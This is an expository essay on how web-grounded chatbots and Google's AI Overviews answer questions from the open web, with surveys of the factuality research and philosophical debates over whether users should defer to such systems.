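# Trust in conversational AI that answers from the open web, and how its errors spread

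## How conversational AI came to answer from the open web

Open-domain conversational AI, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is software that converses in ordinary language on any subject a user raises. Each of these systems runs on a large language model, a program that predicts the next word of a text from patterns in an enormous body of earlier text. Many such systems now search the web before they reply. They fetch pages that look relevant, write a single answer from them and attach links. Google does much the same with AI Overviews, the summaries above its ordinary search results.

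Conversational AI systems that answer from the open web are called web-grounded. An ordinary search engine lists pages and leaves the user to judge them. A web-grounded system chooses among pages that nobody has vetted and summarises them, so a user who opens none of the links sees only the summary. People disagree about whether users should trust it.

Conversational software is much older than language models. ELIZA, written by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum in the 1960s, worked from hand-written rules, and his own staff reportedly became engrossed in talking to it. *State-of-the-art in Open-domain Conversational AI* (Adewumi, Liwicki and Liwicki, 2022) divides later systems into task-based ones, such as those that book plane tickets, and open-domain ones, which talk without restriction about many topics. Engineers can build a booking system around a form to fill in (departure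 city, date, number of seats). *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (Roller, Boureau and colleagues, 2020) noted that such systems work well commercially but do not carry over to new subjects. Open conversation has no form to fill in and no obvious measure of success. In 2020 these researchers, who worked at Facebook, thought that no system could yet keep up such a conversation and stay interesting, consistent, accurate and well-behaved.

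### Retrieval, generation and the hybrid

Adewumi and colleagues looked for the best open-domain systems of 2017 to 2022 and found three designs. A retrieval system picks its reply from a stock of existing ones:

$$\text{response}(c, C) = \arg\max_{r \in C} \frac{c \cdot r}{|c|\,|r|}$$

Here $C$ is the stock, $c$ is the conversation so far and $r$ is a candidate reply. The software turns each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content have vectors pointing in similar directions. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and it reaches 1 when they point the same way. The system computes this cosine for every stored reply and returns the reply with the highest value. It can therefore say only what somebody has already written. As Roller and colleagues pointed out, it cannot mention anything that happened after its developers assembled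 the stock.

A generation system writes its reply one word at a time:

$$r_t = \arg\max_{w \in V} P(w \mid q, r_{t-1}, \ldots, r_1)$$

The model takes the user's message $q$ and the words it has produced so far, and estimates the probability that each word $w$ in its vocabulary $V$ comes next. The system adds the most probable word, or in many systems a random choice among the likely words, and repeats the calculation. This process can produce sentences that nobody has ever written, including false ones. The formula has no separate term for truth, so true continuations are more probable than false ones only to the extent that the training text makes them so.

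The hybrid first retrieves documents and then generates a reply with those documents in view, a method that engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. Andriopoulos and Pouwelse (2023), in *Augmenting LLMs with Knowledge*, set out the arithmetic of an early version from 2020:

$$p(y_i \mid x, y_{1:i-1}) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\; p(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1})$$

For a question $x$, the model predicts the next word $y_i$ separately from each retrieved document $z$. It then averages the predictions, giving more weight to documents that match the question more closely. The weight, $p(z \mid x)$, measures relevance, and nothing in the equation measures the document's reliability. This mattered less in the early version, because all its documents came from Wikipedia.

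Adewumi and colleagues preferred the hybrid for its up-to-date replies and wider knowledge of the world. They also listed sixteen unsolved problems in the field. Most concern the quality of conversation: dull and repetitive replies, little empathy, no stable personality, trouble with idioms, and contradictions over a long exchange. Others concern common sense and the shortage of training text in many languages. Two problems, invented facts ("hallucinations") and outdated facts retained from training, bear directly on false answers. The list does not include the problem of a hybrid retrieving a page that is itself wrong. Researchers then still thought of these systems largely as companions. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, also from 2022, treats some invention as acceptable in chit-chat, provided it involves no severe factual error.

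By late 2023, people were asking chatbots real questions, and *Survey on Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed research on whether the answers were true. It treated models that work alone separately from those that retrieve information, such as Microsoft's Bing Chat. It cited a method that splits a generated biography into single facts and measures the share supported by a reliable reference work. ChatGPT, its predecessor InstructGPT and the web-searching Perplexity scored between 42% and 71%, with lower scores for more obscure people. The survey also noted that models sometimes repeat misinformation from the pages they retrieve. Andriopoulos and Pouwelse, in a student survey that same autumn, were more hopeful, concluding that outside knowledge could address both hallucination and replies that have no basis in a source.

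### Why developers added search

A model's parametric memory is what it can state without looking anything up. The name comes from the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This memory covers events only up to a certain date. Wang and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which was asked when Russia had attacked Kyiv and replied that, as of September 2021, no attack had taken place. The memory is also imprecise. Komeili, Shuster and Weston (2021), in *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation*, compare training to lossy compression, since the model squeezes a huge body of text into a fixed set of numbers and fills the gaps with plausible but wrong detail.

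It is not clear that search fixes this. In one experiment that Wang and colleagues describe, InstructGPT wrote its own background documents for a set of questions, and these contained the right answer more often than the top documents from a retrieval system did. Later work they cite limits that result, finding that a model's success on a factual question depends heavily on how many documents about the subject were in its training text. The case for search is therefore strongest where the facts are recent or obscure. Search also lets the user see where a statement came from.

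Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) reported in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* that retrieval substantially reduced invented facts, as rated by human judges. Komeili's group, also at Facebook, then moved from stored collections to a live search engine. They paired up crowdworkers for 9,633 conversations in which one partner could search the web before replying, and did so on about 85% of their turns. The pages they used came from almost 12,000 sites, and in the part of the data that the researchers broke down by site, Wikipedia accounted for under 9% of queries. A model trained on these conversations would therefore learn to draw on the web at large.

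The model generated a search query from the conversation and composed its reply from five of the resulting pages. Crowdworkers who chatted with it marked 5.3% of its replies as factually incorrect, compared with 7.1% for the same kind of model without search. Each model gave about 750 replies, so the difference is between about 40 errors and 54, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers warned that the websites might contain false information, and left fact-checking to others.

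Facebook used the method in BlenderBot 2, its public chatbot released in 2021. *There is no rose without a thorn* (2022), a critique of that system, reports a larger improvement, with hallucinated knowledge falling from 9.1% to 3.0% when the chatbot used internet search.

Google's LaMDA followed in January 2022. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas et al., 2022) reports that making the model bigger improved its conversation but did much less for its factual accuracy. The team therefore had crowdworkers research factual claims with a search tool and other aids, and trained the model to imitate them. LaMDA drafted a reply and then revised it using what it found, whereas BlenderBot 2 searched before writing. The team measured "groundedness", which is the share, among replies that made claims about the outside world, that authoritative sources could support. They also measured "citation accuracy",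 but this counted only how many of those replies gave the web address of a source. They acknowledged that grounding does not guarantee truth, but thought it let users judge a reply by the reliability of its source and how faithfully the reply reproduced it, a benefit that depends on someone making that judgement.

The clearest early test of what search adds is BlenderBot 3, which Meta (formerly Facebook) released in August 2022. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) wrote questions about topics in the news, put them to their system and to InstructGPT, which could not search, and asked people to compare the answers in pairs. Judges found BlenderBot 3 more current in 82% of pairs and more specific in 76%, but they split 51 to 49 on which answer was more true.

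Part of the explanation is that InstructGPT often declined to say anything about the news, which gave it fewer chances to make false claims. The rest is that BlenderBot 3 tended to copy text straight from its search results, some of which were out of date or wrong. Its developers had trained it to copy so that it would not make things up.

Meanwhile, other laboratories, including OpenAI with WebGPT and DeepMind with GopherCite, were training models to quote or cite their evidence. The systems people now use every day combine search and citation.

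### From a question to a cited answer

Companies do not publish full details of their systems, but the outline is well known. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot for a porridge recipe for a ten-month-old, then types, "Can I sweeten it with honey?"

1. The system decides whether to search at all. BlenderBot 3 did this as a separate yes-or-no step. Google decides by criteria of its own, which it does not publish in detail, whether a search gets an AI Overview.
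2. The model rewrites the question. "It" means nothing to a search engine, so the model draws on the earlier messages and produces something like "honey safe for 10 month old baby". It may produce several such queries.
3. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages: perhaps a national health service's advice on infant feeding, a baby-food company, a recipe blog and a forum thread.
4. The system cuts the pages into passages and keeps the few that best match the query, often by the same comparison of vectors as in the retrieval formula. In one of their set-ups, Komeili and colleagues used passages of 100 words, 250 million of them.
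5. The model writes the answer word by word, with the passages and the conversation in view. Its parametric memory stays in play, so a sentence may come from a passage, from training or from a mixture of the two.
6. The system attaches citations. Some models write the link markers as they go, while other systems match finished sentences to passages afterwards.

Google's AI Overviews follow the same pattern. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) describes a version of Google's Gemini model combined with the company's ranking system and its database of facts. Every claim is meant to trace back to a particular page. Google argues that this makes the summaries less likely to contain invented claims than the output of other language models.

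### Accuracy, support and credibility

The right answer to the parent is no. Honey can carry spores of the bacterium that causes infant botulism, and health authorities advise against giving it to babies before their first birthday. An answer that states this is accurate, meaning that it is true, whether or not its source supports it.

Support is a relation between an answer and the page it cites. Wang and colleagues describe a test that puts "According to" and the source's name in front of the statement, then asks whether any ordinary listener would agree with the resulting sentence. The listener doesn't need to know whether the statement itself is true. Source credibility is how reliable a site is in general, as scored by experts or a checklist. It doesn't establish whether a given page is right or whether an answer has reported that page correctly.

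The honey question shows how these come apart:

| Answer to the parent | Page it cites | Accurate? | Supported? | Credible source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, from six months | Recipe blog that gives six months as the starting age | No | Yes | No |
| No, wait until the first birthday | Blog post on the vitamins in honey, with nothing about babies | Yes | No | No |
| Yes, from six months | Health service page that advises waiting until twelve months | No | No | Yes |
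| No, wait until the first birthday | The same health service page | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A parent who opens the recipe blog will find that it matches the answer, but checking it doesn't make them any safer. One who opens the post about vitamins may reasonably reject advice that was correct. The health service looks like the most trustworthy source of all, but it is cited beside a dangerously wrong answer, which a parent who reads only the name may believe.

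Xu and colleagues scored the sites that AI Overviews cite and separately checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. The two results were largely independent. If that holds generally, a system restricted to reputable sites could still misreport what they say.

### How many people see these answers

In July 2025 Google said that more than 2 billion people saw AI Overviews, and Xu and colleagues report that the number has grown since. The feature was available in seven countries in 2024 and in 229 countries and territories a year later. People don't have to choose to use it, as they do with a chatbot, because the summary appears at the top of an ordinary search page. Some readers may not realise that a machine wrote it.

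How often an AI Overview appears depends on how people phrase their searches. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, the same researchers ran 55,393 trending searches through Google and got an AI Overview for 13.7% of them. The share was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest. These were popular searches from a single location in the United States, so the percentages do not describe all searches. They do suggest that someone who types a full question, as the parent with the porridge did, will usually get a written answer before any list of pages.

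There are three main views on what that person should do with it. One is that people should not rely on these systems for answers at all. Another is that they may defer to a system with a good enough record, as they defer to a doctor whose reasoning they cannot check. The third is that people may use these systems as long as they check what they read and providers are liable for what their systems tell people.

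## The case against relying on these systems for answers

The view that people should not rely on web-grounded systems for answers is older than ChatGPT. Its strongest form still lets people use them, but only to find sources. For example, a parent may ask a chatbot which health authorities publish advice about honey, then open those pages and decide from them. On this view, the parent should not treat the chatbot's own yes or no as settling the question, even if the chatbot is nearly always right.

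### A proposal to replace the search engine

The argument began as a reply to researchers at Google. In *Rethinking Search*, Metzler, Tay and colleagues (2021) complained that people with a question want an expert's answer, but search engines give them a ranked list to read and choose from. Language models could write an answer, but the researchers called them dilettantes. The models made things up, and they could not cite the documents behind a statement because their training had linked words to other words, not to particular documents.

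Their remedy was to train one model on words and document identifiers together. It could then respond to a question with prose, a list of documents, or prose that cited documents. It would also replace the search index, the stored record of which words appear on which pages. Asked about the health benefits and risks of red wine, it would lay out the evidence on both sides with references. The researchers wanted such answers to draw on authoritative sources and cover a range of perspectives. They presented this as a research proposal, not a plan for a Google product.

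Unlike the system Metzler and colleagues proposed, today's web-grounded systems keep the index and pass its results to the model. They still give the user something close to what the proposal described, a single written answer with citations.

### Searching as a way of learning

In *Situating Search* (2022), the information scientist Chirag Shah and the linguist Emily Bender, both at the University of Washington, responded to this proposal and two related Google projects, including LaMDA. One of their technical objections was that language models learn only the form of language, so a model that gets a sum right has assembled a suitable string from its training text without reasoning. That claim has not held up, since language models now solve hard mathematical problems whose solutions were not in their training text. But Shah and Bender put more weight on another objection, which concerns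 what people do when they search and does not depend on how capable the model is.

Shah and Bender borrowed a scheme that describes any search by four either-or choices. The searcher may want a known item or may be scanning to see what exists, and may be picking something out or learning about a subject. They may be able to specify what they want or only recognise it when they see it, and they may want information itself or a description of where to find it. These choices combine into 16 strategies, and one person may use several in an evening. A system that turns a question into an answer suits someone who already knows exactly what they want. Shah and Bender accepted that it could handle such simple lookups, except for questions where a confident mistake could hurt someone, such as how many drinks are safe on an opioid painkiller.

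Someone types, "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" The matching pages belong to state and local governments, religious and secular charities, and companies that prey on people in trouble. A list of results shows that all of these exist. A single answer may draw on any mixture of them, and the reader doesn't learn that there were different sources to choose from.

The University of Washington (2022) reported another example, involving a friend of Bender's who wanted to speak to an advice nurse. After a long wait on hold, the friend reached a nurse who could not help because the friend belonged to the wrong medical plan. People who don't know that the right number depends on their insurer won't think to mention their insurer. Links from several hospitals and insurance companies would at least have hinted that the insurer mattered.

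Bender (2024), in *Information literacy and chatbots as search*, states the argument most broadly. An ordinary search engine might respond to a medical query with results from a university hospital, the commercial site WebMD, the television doctor Dr. Oz and a patients' forum. Someone who looks through these learns about the condition and also about the sources, which helps with the next search. A chatbot's answer, even a correct one, teaches the user only about the condition.

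Shah and Bender (2024), in *Envisioning Information Access Systems*, call the effort of looking for information "friction" and argue that some of it is useful, because it gives people a chance to question a result or notice that they asked the wrong thing. They also show that software can reverse a passage's meaning by taking it out of context. In October 2021, Google displayed a summary of a University of Utah page about helping someone who has had a seizure. The summary presented as things to do several actions that the page listed under the words "Do not".

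Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026), in *Learning by Chatting?*, randomly assigned 80 people to use ChatGPT or Google to learn about nutrition and meal planning, and asked them to spend at least ten minutes a day on it for eight days. The Google users switched off AI Overviews, and everyone kept a diary of how they had searched. None of the 98 diary entries from ChatGPT users mentioned choosing information by the credibility of its source, while 43 of the 140 entries from Google users did. Google users also described checking a claim against another source more often, in 27 entries compared with 3.

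The effect on what people learned is much less certain. Google users averaged 12.86 on the final test and ChatGPT users 11.62, but only 21 Google users and 14 ChatGPT users finished, and the gap could be due to chance. (The researchers report p = 0.069, apparently from a one-sided test; the usual two-sided test would give about 0.14.) The largest difference was on a question about interpreting a nutrition label, which 95% of Google users and 57% of ChatGPT users got right. Some ChatGPT users had complained in their diaries that they never saw a real label. But the researchers compared nine multiple-choice questions, which makes it more likely that at least one would differ by chance.

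*Can You Tell Me?* (2026) describes a study with contrary evidence. Yang and colleagues found that people who had a chat tool alongside ordinary search interacted with fewer search results but learned more, at least as measured straight after the task. So a written answer can teach people the subject. The diaries support a narrower claim, that people who get their answers from a chatbot have less practice in judging sources.

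### Taking someone's word

A different argument comes from the philosophy of testimony, which asks why being told something gives a person reason to believe it. One theory treats testimony as ordinary evidence: a speaker who has usually been right is probably right this time. The philosopher Richard Moran thinks this leaves something out. In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), he distinguishes believing a speaker from merely believing the statement.

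Suppose a nurse tells the parent not to give the baby honey. The nurse takes responsibility for the truth of that advice, which is part of the parent's reason to believe it. If a grandparent objects, the parent can refer them to the nurse, and if the advice is wrong, the parent has a complaint against her. If the parent only notices that the nurse keeps honey away from her own baby, that is perhaps equally good evidence, but the nurse has not given anyone her word. Philosophers call theories of this kind assurance theories. Edward Hinchman, who defends another of them, describes telling as an invitation to trust.

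A program can produce the nurse's sentence but cannot take responsibility for it. On an assurance theory, then, a chatbot's answer does not give the special kind of reason for belief that telling gives, however reliable the chatbot is. The writer of a cited page can give that reason, but only for the words on the page, not for a model's summary of them. This is perhaps the best argument for using these systems to find sources, because a link can lead to someone who will take responsibility for the claim. Assurance is not enough by itself, since a quack can also give his word. On Moran's account, whether assurance gives a good reason also depends on such things as the speaker's knowledge and honesty.

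Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth, even when what it writes is true, because its designers built it to produce text that resembles human writing. They take the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom a liar cares what the truth is and tries to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care either way. They call ChatGPT's indifference "soft" bullshit. "Hard" bullshit requires an attempt to mislead people about what the speaker is up to, and whether ChatGPT qualifies depends on whether a program can have intentions. They dislike the word "hallucination" because it suggests that the system normally perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it. In their view, connecting the model to a database makes true statements more likely but does not guarantee them.

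The premise about design is weaker than it was, because developers now train models for accuracy as well as plausibility. Google, for example, trained LaMDA to imitate people checking facts. Such training gives the truth some influence on what a model writes, though it doesn't show that the model cares about the truth.

### Grounding, instruments and ranked lists

Much of this criticism targeted models that answered from what they had learned in training. A web-grounded system retrieves pages and links to them, which answers the complaint that nobody can trace where a statement came from. In 2024, Shah and Bender granted that showing the source documents somewhat reduces the risk of misleading people. A web-grounded system can also prompt a user to name their insurer, or list several kinds of help with an eviction.

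An answer can cite a real source and still leave out context that changes the meaning. In November 2023, Memon and West (2024), in *Search engines post-ChatGPT*, typed "problems with abort" into an early version of Google's generated answers. The answer said that abortion had made women four times more likely to develop an infection, and cited an article in The Texas Tribune. The article gave that figure for women whose waters had broken too early and who had *not* had an abortion. The link was real, and anyone who opened it could have found the mistake. Bender argues that the summary itself discourages people from opening links, which click data can test. She also points out that readers have trouble noticing what a summary omits.

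The reply to the philosophers is that people rightly trust instruments. A parent checking a child's fever is right to believe the thermometer, though it cannot vouch for its reading or care whether it is true. This reply seems correct. If a system's answers match the facts often enough, they are good evidence, and neither the assurance theory nor the charge of bullshit shows otherwise. But a thermometer measures one quantity, and its maker has tested it over the range in which people use it. A chatbot answers questions on everything from infant feeding to tax law, and its wrong answers can be as fluent as its right ones. Trust in it therefore has to rest on its record with the kind of question being asked, much as some theories of expert authority would require of a human adviser.

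Courts may also hold a company responsible for what its program says. In June 2026, a court in Munich held Google responsible, in a preliminary ruling, for allegedly defamatory information in AI Overviews, according to eWeek's *Google AI and the End of Search as We Know It*. That gives an injured person somebody to sue, but it doesn't mean anyone has vouched for the answer when the user reads it.

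Bender argues that a system that is right 95% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people trust it more and are less able to catch the remaining errors. There is some support for the claim about trust. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025) describes an early study by Capra and Arguello in which students tended to trust unfamiliar claims from an AI chat tool when the claims appeared beside facts they already knew.

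In 100 answers, the better system makes 5 errors and the worse one makes 50. Even if users of the better system caught none of its errors, users of the worse one would have to catch at least 46 to be misled less often. Bender's point is more convincing about what people use the answers for than about how often they are misled. People might plan a baby's diet with a system that is usually right, though they wouldn't with one that is wrong half the time.

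Defenders of written answers also point out that ranked lists steer readers, which Shah and Bender acknowledge. They cite Safiya Noble's research on how searches for "Black girls" returned pages of links to pornography, and they worry that people take such results for an objective picture of the world. They defend lists because the results appear side by side with their addresses, so a reader can ask where they came from and what is missing. Bender adds that the faults of commercial search engines do not justify a change that leaves the commercial interest in place.

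Still, a list of search results only helps people who compare the results. In the experiment by Mittal and colleagues, about seven in ten diary entries from Google users did not mention credibility either. People leave things out of diaries, and the researchers warn against treating these counts as measurements. But someone who opens only the top result gets little of the education that Shah and Bender describe.

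### The critics since 2025

Critics have mostly held their position as the products have changed. In May 2026 Google announced a redesign of its search engine that, according to *Google's AI Shift Is Causing a Collective Freak-Out* (Olson, 2026), will overshadow the familiar page of blue links. Bender replied in a social media thread that opens "Wow some terrible reporting about Google's latest horrible ideas". She objected to treating the "importantly effortful" work of navigating sources as the drudgery of clicking on links, and referred readers back to the 2022 and 2024 papers.

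Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* that citations can make the problem worse by suggesting that the system has already done the checking. The conversational format adds to this, since people expect a conversation partner to be cooperative and don't expect to have to dispute each reply. They base their case on the design of chatbots and on earlier research, not on a new experiment.

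Other researchers have begun to ask how much of the effort is worth keeping, since some of it, such as closing pop-up windows, teaches people little. At a workshop in 2026, researchers who study how people search discussed which kinds of thinking users should not hand over to a system, and how a system might nudge them to do that thinking themselves. The *Report on CHIIR 2026 Workshop on Generative AI and Academic Search* (2026) also records the idea that a system could help learners less as they improve. These proposals assume that people will keep using such systems, which Bender would prefer they didn't.

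For now, people who want to follow the critics' advice can still get a more traditional Google search by typing a query and pressing enter. Google says AI Mode, the conversational alternative, has more than a billion monthly users. Google often puts people into AI Mode by default, so many of these users did not choose it, according to beSpacific's *Google's 'New Era for AI Search' May Threaten Democracy*.

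## The case for deferring to systems with a good record

A parent who ignores the chatbot and reads the health service's page on honey is still relying on someone else. The parent has not tested honey for spores or studied cases of infant botulism, and the person who wrote the page probably hasn't either. The parent is deferring, which means adopting a belief because a source states it, without weighing the evidence oneself. People who defend deference to AI systems start from such reliance on others. They argue that trust should follow reliability, so if a system answers some kind of question correctly much more often than the user would, the user should accept its answers to such questions, even though the system cannot vouch for them.

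### Relying on others

The classic argument is in Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He could look into any one of these, but not all. Scientists are in the same position. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, whose data took about 50 physicists perhaps 50 person-years to collect. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had worked out a given number in the paper.

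Hardwig concludes that a layperson can have good reasons to believe something without any evidence about the matter itself, because the reasons can concern the expert who has done the necessary work. He goes further and argues that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. In his view, a patient whose doctors disagree should not read up on the illness and make their own diagnosis, because even a lesser expert's opinion is better than a layperson's. This contradicts the critics' advice to open the pages and decide from them. Hardwig allows exceptions, such as when the expert is lying, has a stake in the outcome or is covering for colleagues.

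Hardwig also requires that a chain of people relying on one another end with someone who has the evidence. When a web-grounded system answers a question about honey from a health service's page, the chain leads back to doctors who investigated sick babies, but an answer from a recipe blog may not lead back to anyone with evidence. So his argument supports deferring to a system only if there is reason to think its answers usually come from people who have the evidence.

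### Choosing whom to believe

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objected that Hardwig's account made the layperson's trust blind. He imagined a novice listening to two supposed experts who disagree, and listed five things the novice could use to judge between them: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials and standing, their interests, and their past records.

Some ways a novice can judge experts help little with a chatbot. A novice cannot check most of an expert's premises and may have to judge by performance, such as which expert has a reply to every point. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies can come from practice in debating, and a chatbot's replies are quick and smooth whether or not they are correct.

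Interests are easier to find out about, and they can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs that found 38% of reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A chatbot that summarises such research may pass on its slant, and the company that runs the chatbot has commercial interests too.

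Goldman thinks past records may be the best evidence, but a novice who doesn't know the right answers seems unable to mark an expert's work. His solution is that some questions become easy to answer with time. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. Similarly, someone who could not have diagnosed a broken air conditioner can tell whether the repair worked.

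Chatbot users can see for themselves whether an answer about fixing a dishwasher worked, but they can't judge every answer this way. Infant botulism is rare, so most babies who eat honey come to no harm, and a parent who gave a baby honey on a chatbot's wrong advice would probably remember the advice as good. For questions like this, the record has to come from testers who check a system's answers against established facts.

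### Replacing one's own reasons

A user who knows that a system has a good record could weigh its answer against everything else they know or simply adopt it. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Zagzebski argues for adopting it. She holds that the fact that an authority believes something should replace a person's other reasons on the matter rather than be added to them, which philosophers call preemption. Her example is a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver may be in a hurry and may want to avoid a ticket, but neither reason counts in the decision to stop.

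Zagzebski argues that preemption is justified when a person conscientiously judges that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working the matter out themselves. She considers this compatible with thinking for oneself, since the person's own judgement picks the authority. According to Baril's review of *Epistemic Authority*, she even counts thermometers and GPS devices as authorities. On this theory, a source can be an authority without being able to give its word.

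The main argument for preemption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz and concerns track records. Suppose that a system is right on 91% of yes-or-no questions and that a user alone is right on 70%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that the user is no more likely to be wrong where the system is wrong. Over 1,000 questions, the results would be:

| | User right | User wrong |
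|---|---|---|
| System right | 637 | 273 |
| System wrong | 63 | 27 |

They disagree on 336 questions, and the system is right on 273 of those, or 81%. With $s$ for the system's accuracy and $u$ for the user's, the general formula is:

$$P(\text{system right} \mid \text{they disagree}) = \frac{s(1-u)}{s(1-u) + u(1-s)}$$

A user who always defers to the system gets 910 answers right, while one who defers in a random half of the disagreements gets 805. Raz argues that any such compromise lowers the user's score because it replaces better judgements with worse ones.

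Lackey (2018) replies in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* that this doesn't show people should set aside their own reasons. A user could weigh all the evidence, find that the system's record outweighs the rest every time, and still get 910 right. She also thinks people would do better to follow the authority except when what it says is highly doubtful.

Zagzebski's answer to the problem of absurd advice is that a patient may stop regarding a doctor as an authority if the doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. But Lackey points out that the advice looks absurd only because the patient weighs it against what they already know, which preemption was supposed to rule out.

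Lackey seems to be right about this, but her exception allows less independence than it might appear to. Overruling the system raises the user's score only if the user is right more than half the times they do it. In the example, the system is right in 273 disagreements and wrong in 63, so strong doubts would have to be more than 4.3 times as common when it is wrong as when it is right. If the user has strong doubts in 40 of the 63 cases and in 20 of the 273, acting on them raises the score from 910 to 930. If a more suspicious user doubts the same 40 but also 100 of the 273, the score falls to 850.

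Lackey thinks people should treat experts as advisers, whose opinions are evidence to weigh alongside other evidence. A good adviser explains things clearly, listens and answers questions, and a layperson can judge these qualities even without knowing who is right. Chatbots can show all of these qualities even when they are wrong. But Lackey accepts that an adviser must also be reliable.

### Applying the argument to AI

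Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can be an authority. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, conclude that AI systems, including language models, cannot be experts and can have only a weak kind of authority in certain contexts. Hauswald (2025) proposes revising the usual account of authority to include language models. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, objects that nobody can hold a language model accountable, and that nothing can be an authority if it cannot take responsibility. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend the comparison between AI and human experts. They say it was meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that AI is an expert.

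Part of this dispute is about the word "authority". The user in the example gets 910 answers right by deferring to the system and 700 by not consulting it, whether or not the system deserves that word. But accountability does affect reliability. A nurse who may have to answer for a mistake has a reason to be careful with the next patient, which is a reason to expect the nurse's good record to continue. A chatbot has no such reason to be careful, although the company behind it may.

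Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, offers a rule that people could actually follow. Where a system has shown that it is more reliable than the user, the user should defer by default, but should hold back in four situations:

- the question lies outside the area in which the system has proved itself;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
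- the user has a reason that the system has plausibly not considered.

A parent whose baby has a rare condition, for instance, may have information that the chatbot lacks. Lange thinks few current systems qualify for deference under this rule. The closest are narrow ones, such as programs that read medical scans and have been through clinical trials. Their task is well defined, so a doctor can tell when a case falls outside it, whereas users of an open-domain system have no such boundary.

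### Which record applies

Now suppose the user asks a kind of question that the system gets right only 60% of the time, while the user is still right 70% of the time. Over 1,000 such questions, they disagree on 460. The system is right on 180 of these, or about 39%, so the user should keep their own answer.

Both sets of figures could describe the same system. If it answers 972 of 1,000 easy questions and 120 of 200 hard ones correctly, it gets 1,092 of 1,200 right, or 91%. Someone who knows only that average cannot tell whether the system's chance of being right in a disagreement is 81%, 39%, or something else.

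Questions that are hard for the system may be hard for the user too. If the user can only guess, and so is right half the time, a system with 60% accuracy is still right in 60% of their disagreements. If their errors are independent, the system is more likely to be right in a disagreement whenever it is more accurate than the user. The user therefore needs to compare the system's record with their own on the same kind of question, but few people keep a record of either.

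It is also unclear which questions count as the same kind. The honey question is about infant feeding and food safety. It is also a yes-or-no question, a follow-up in a longer conversation, and one that many reliable pages cover. The system may have a different record on each of these kinds, and nothing in the question shows which record to use. Statisticians and philosophers call this the reference class problem. A narrower class resembles the case more closely, but testers will have marked fewer answers in it.

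By marking 50 answers to one kind of question, a tester can usually tell a system that is right 91% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time, but nobody can test every kind of question that people ask.

Users can sometimes tell that a question is difficult for a chatbot. In the tests that Wang and colleagues reviewed, chatbots' biographies were less accurate for more obscure people, so someone who asks about a candidate for the local council has reason to be careful. Other difficult questions look ordinary. People who have never looked into a subject have the most reason to ask about it, but they may not know that most of the pages about it are poor.

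Even a detailed record can go out of date. A doctor's results last year are good evidence about this year because the doctor is the same. A company can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the chatbot's name, and the pages it retrieves change even when the model does not. Goldman accepts the inference that people trained by a proven expert are probably good too, and a similar inference from one model to its successor is reasonable. But a new model can be better on average and still be worse on one kind of question. The remedy is to repeat the tests after each change, which is much easier with software than with doctors.

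### When user and system share a source

The example assumed independent errors, but a chatbot and its user may have relied on the same web page. Suppose a parent believes that honey is safe for babies from six months because a recipe blog gave that age. The chatbot retrieves the same blog and gives the same age, which makes the parent more confident without adding any new evidence.

Goldman shows why with a formula for how strongly two people's agreement supports a claim $H$. Let $X$ mean that one person believes $H$, and $Y$ that the other does:

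$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability that $X$ believes the claim if it is true, divided by the probability that $X$ believes it if it is false. The right-hand fraction is the same ratio for $Y$, given that $X$ already believes the claim. If $Y$ repeats whatever $X$ believes, true or false, this fraction equals 1 and $Y$'s agreement adds no evidence. The same holds if both repeat a third source. Goldman's examples include a guru's followers and people passing on a rumour.

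When user and system share more errors but their accuracies stay the same, the system is more likely to be right when they disagree. If the system is still right 91% of the time and the user 70%, but both are wrong on 60 questions in 1,000 instead of 27, they agree on 730 questions and are right on 670 of them. Their agreement is therefore correct 92% of the time, down from 96%. They disagree on 270, and the system is right on 240 of these, or 89%, up from 81%. Always deferring to the system still gives 910 right answers.

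So shared errors are not an argument against deferring, but they are a reason not to treat agreement as confirmation. They also make the system's mistakes harder to notice. The user disagrees with only 30 of the system's 90 wrong answers when errors are shared, compared with 63 when they are independent. Asking a second chatbot may not help much if it searches the same pages.

### Understanding, skill and the alternatives

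A person can accept a correct answer without understanding why it is correct. Christoph Jäger argues in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) that preemption gives the wrong result when a person and an authority already agree, because the person would have to discard their own good reasons. He prefers a "Socratic" authority, who helps people understand. Baril makes a related point about moral and religious questions. She thinks reaching a view on them through one's own understanding is part of living well.

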